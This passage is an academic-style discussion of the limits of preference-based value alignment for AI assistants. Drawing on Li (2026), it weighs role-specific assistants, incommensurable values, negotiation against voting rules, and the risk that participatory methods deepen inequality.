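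As part of this criticism, Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that people may adapt their preferences to bad circumstances or act against what they say they want. In one pair of experiments that Li cites, about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference couldn't explain. A comparison between two responses also leaves out people's reasons, and rejecting an answer as dishonest gives more guidance than just marking it as worse.

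Building assistants for particular roles could make the remaining choices easier. In Li's example, nurses may emphasise patient advocacy while physicians emphasise diagnosis, but both follow the same principles of medical ethics. Pooling their preferences could hide both the differences between the roles and the principles they share. An assistant built for one role also affects fewer people and may raise fewer disputes than a model for everyone. If some values are incommensurable, people will leave more pairs of options unranked. This can restore an undefeated target if the developer counts indecision as support for the existing behaviour.

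Negotiation lets people give reasons, trade concessions and accept a norm as fair even if it isn't their favourite, which adding up preferences can't do. But if "agree" means that everyone must consent, negotiation favours the default, as any unanimity rule does. If it means something less, the participants need a voting rule. They also need to know what the AI's role is and who has a stake in it. These questions may have workable answers for a hospital assistant, but a general-purpose assistant's role is so broad that defining it raises most of the original disagreements again.

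Negotiation also takes time and organisation, which some groups have more of than others. Li cites research in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States proposed rules for AI that differed from developers' rules, which is a good reason to include these groups. But Li warns that participation could worsen existing inequalities, because communities have to do the work of stating and defending their own values.
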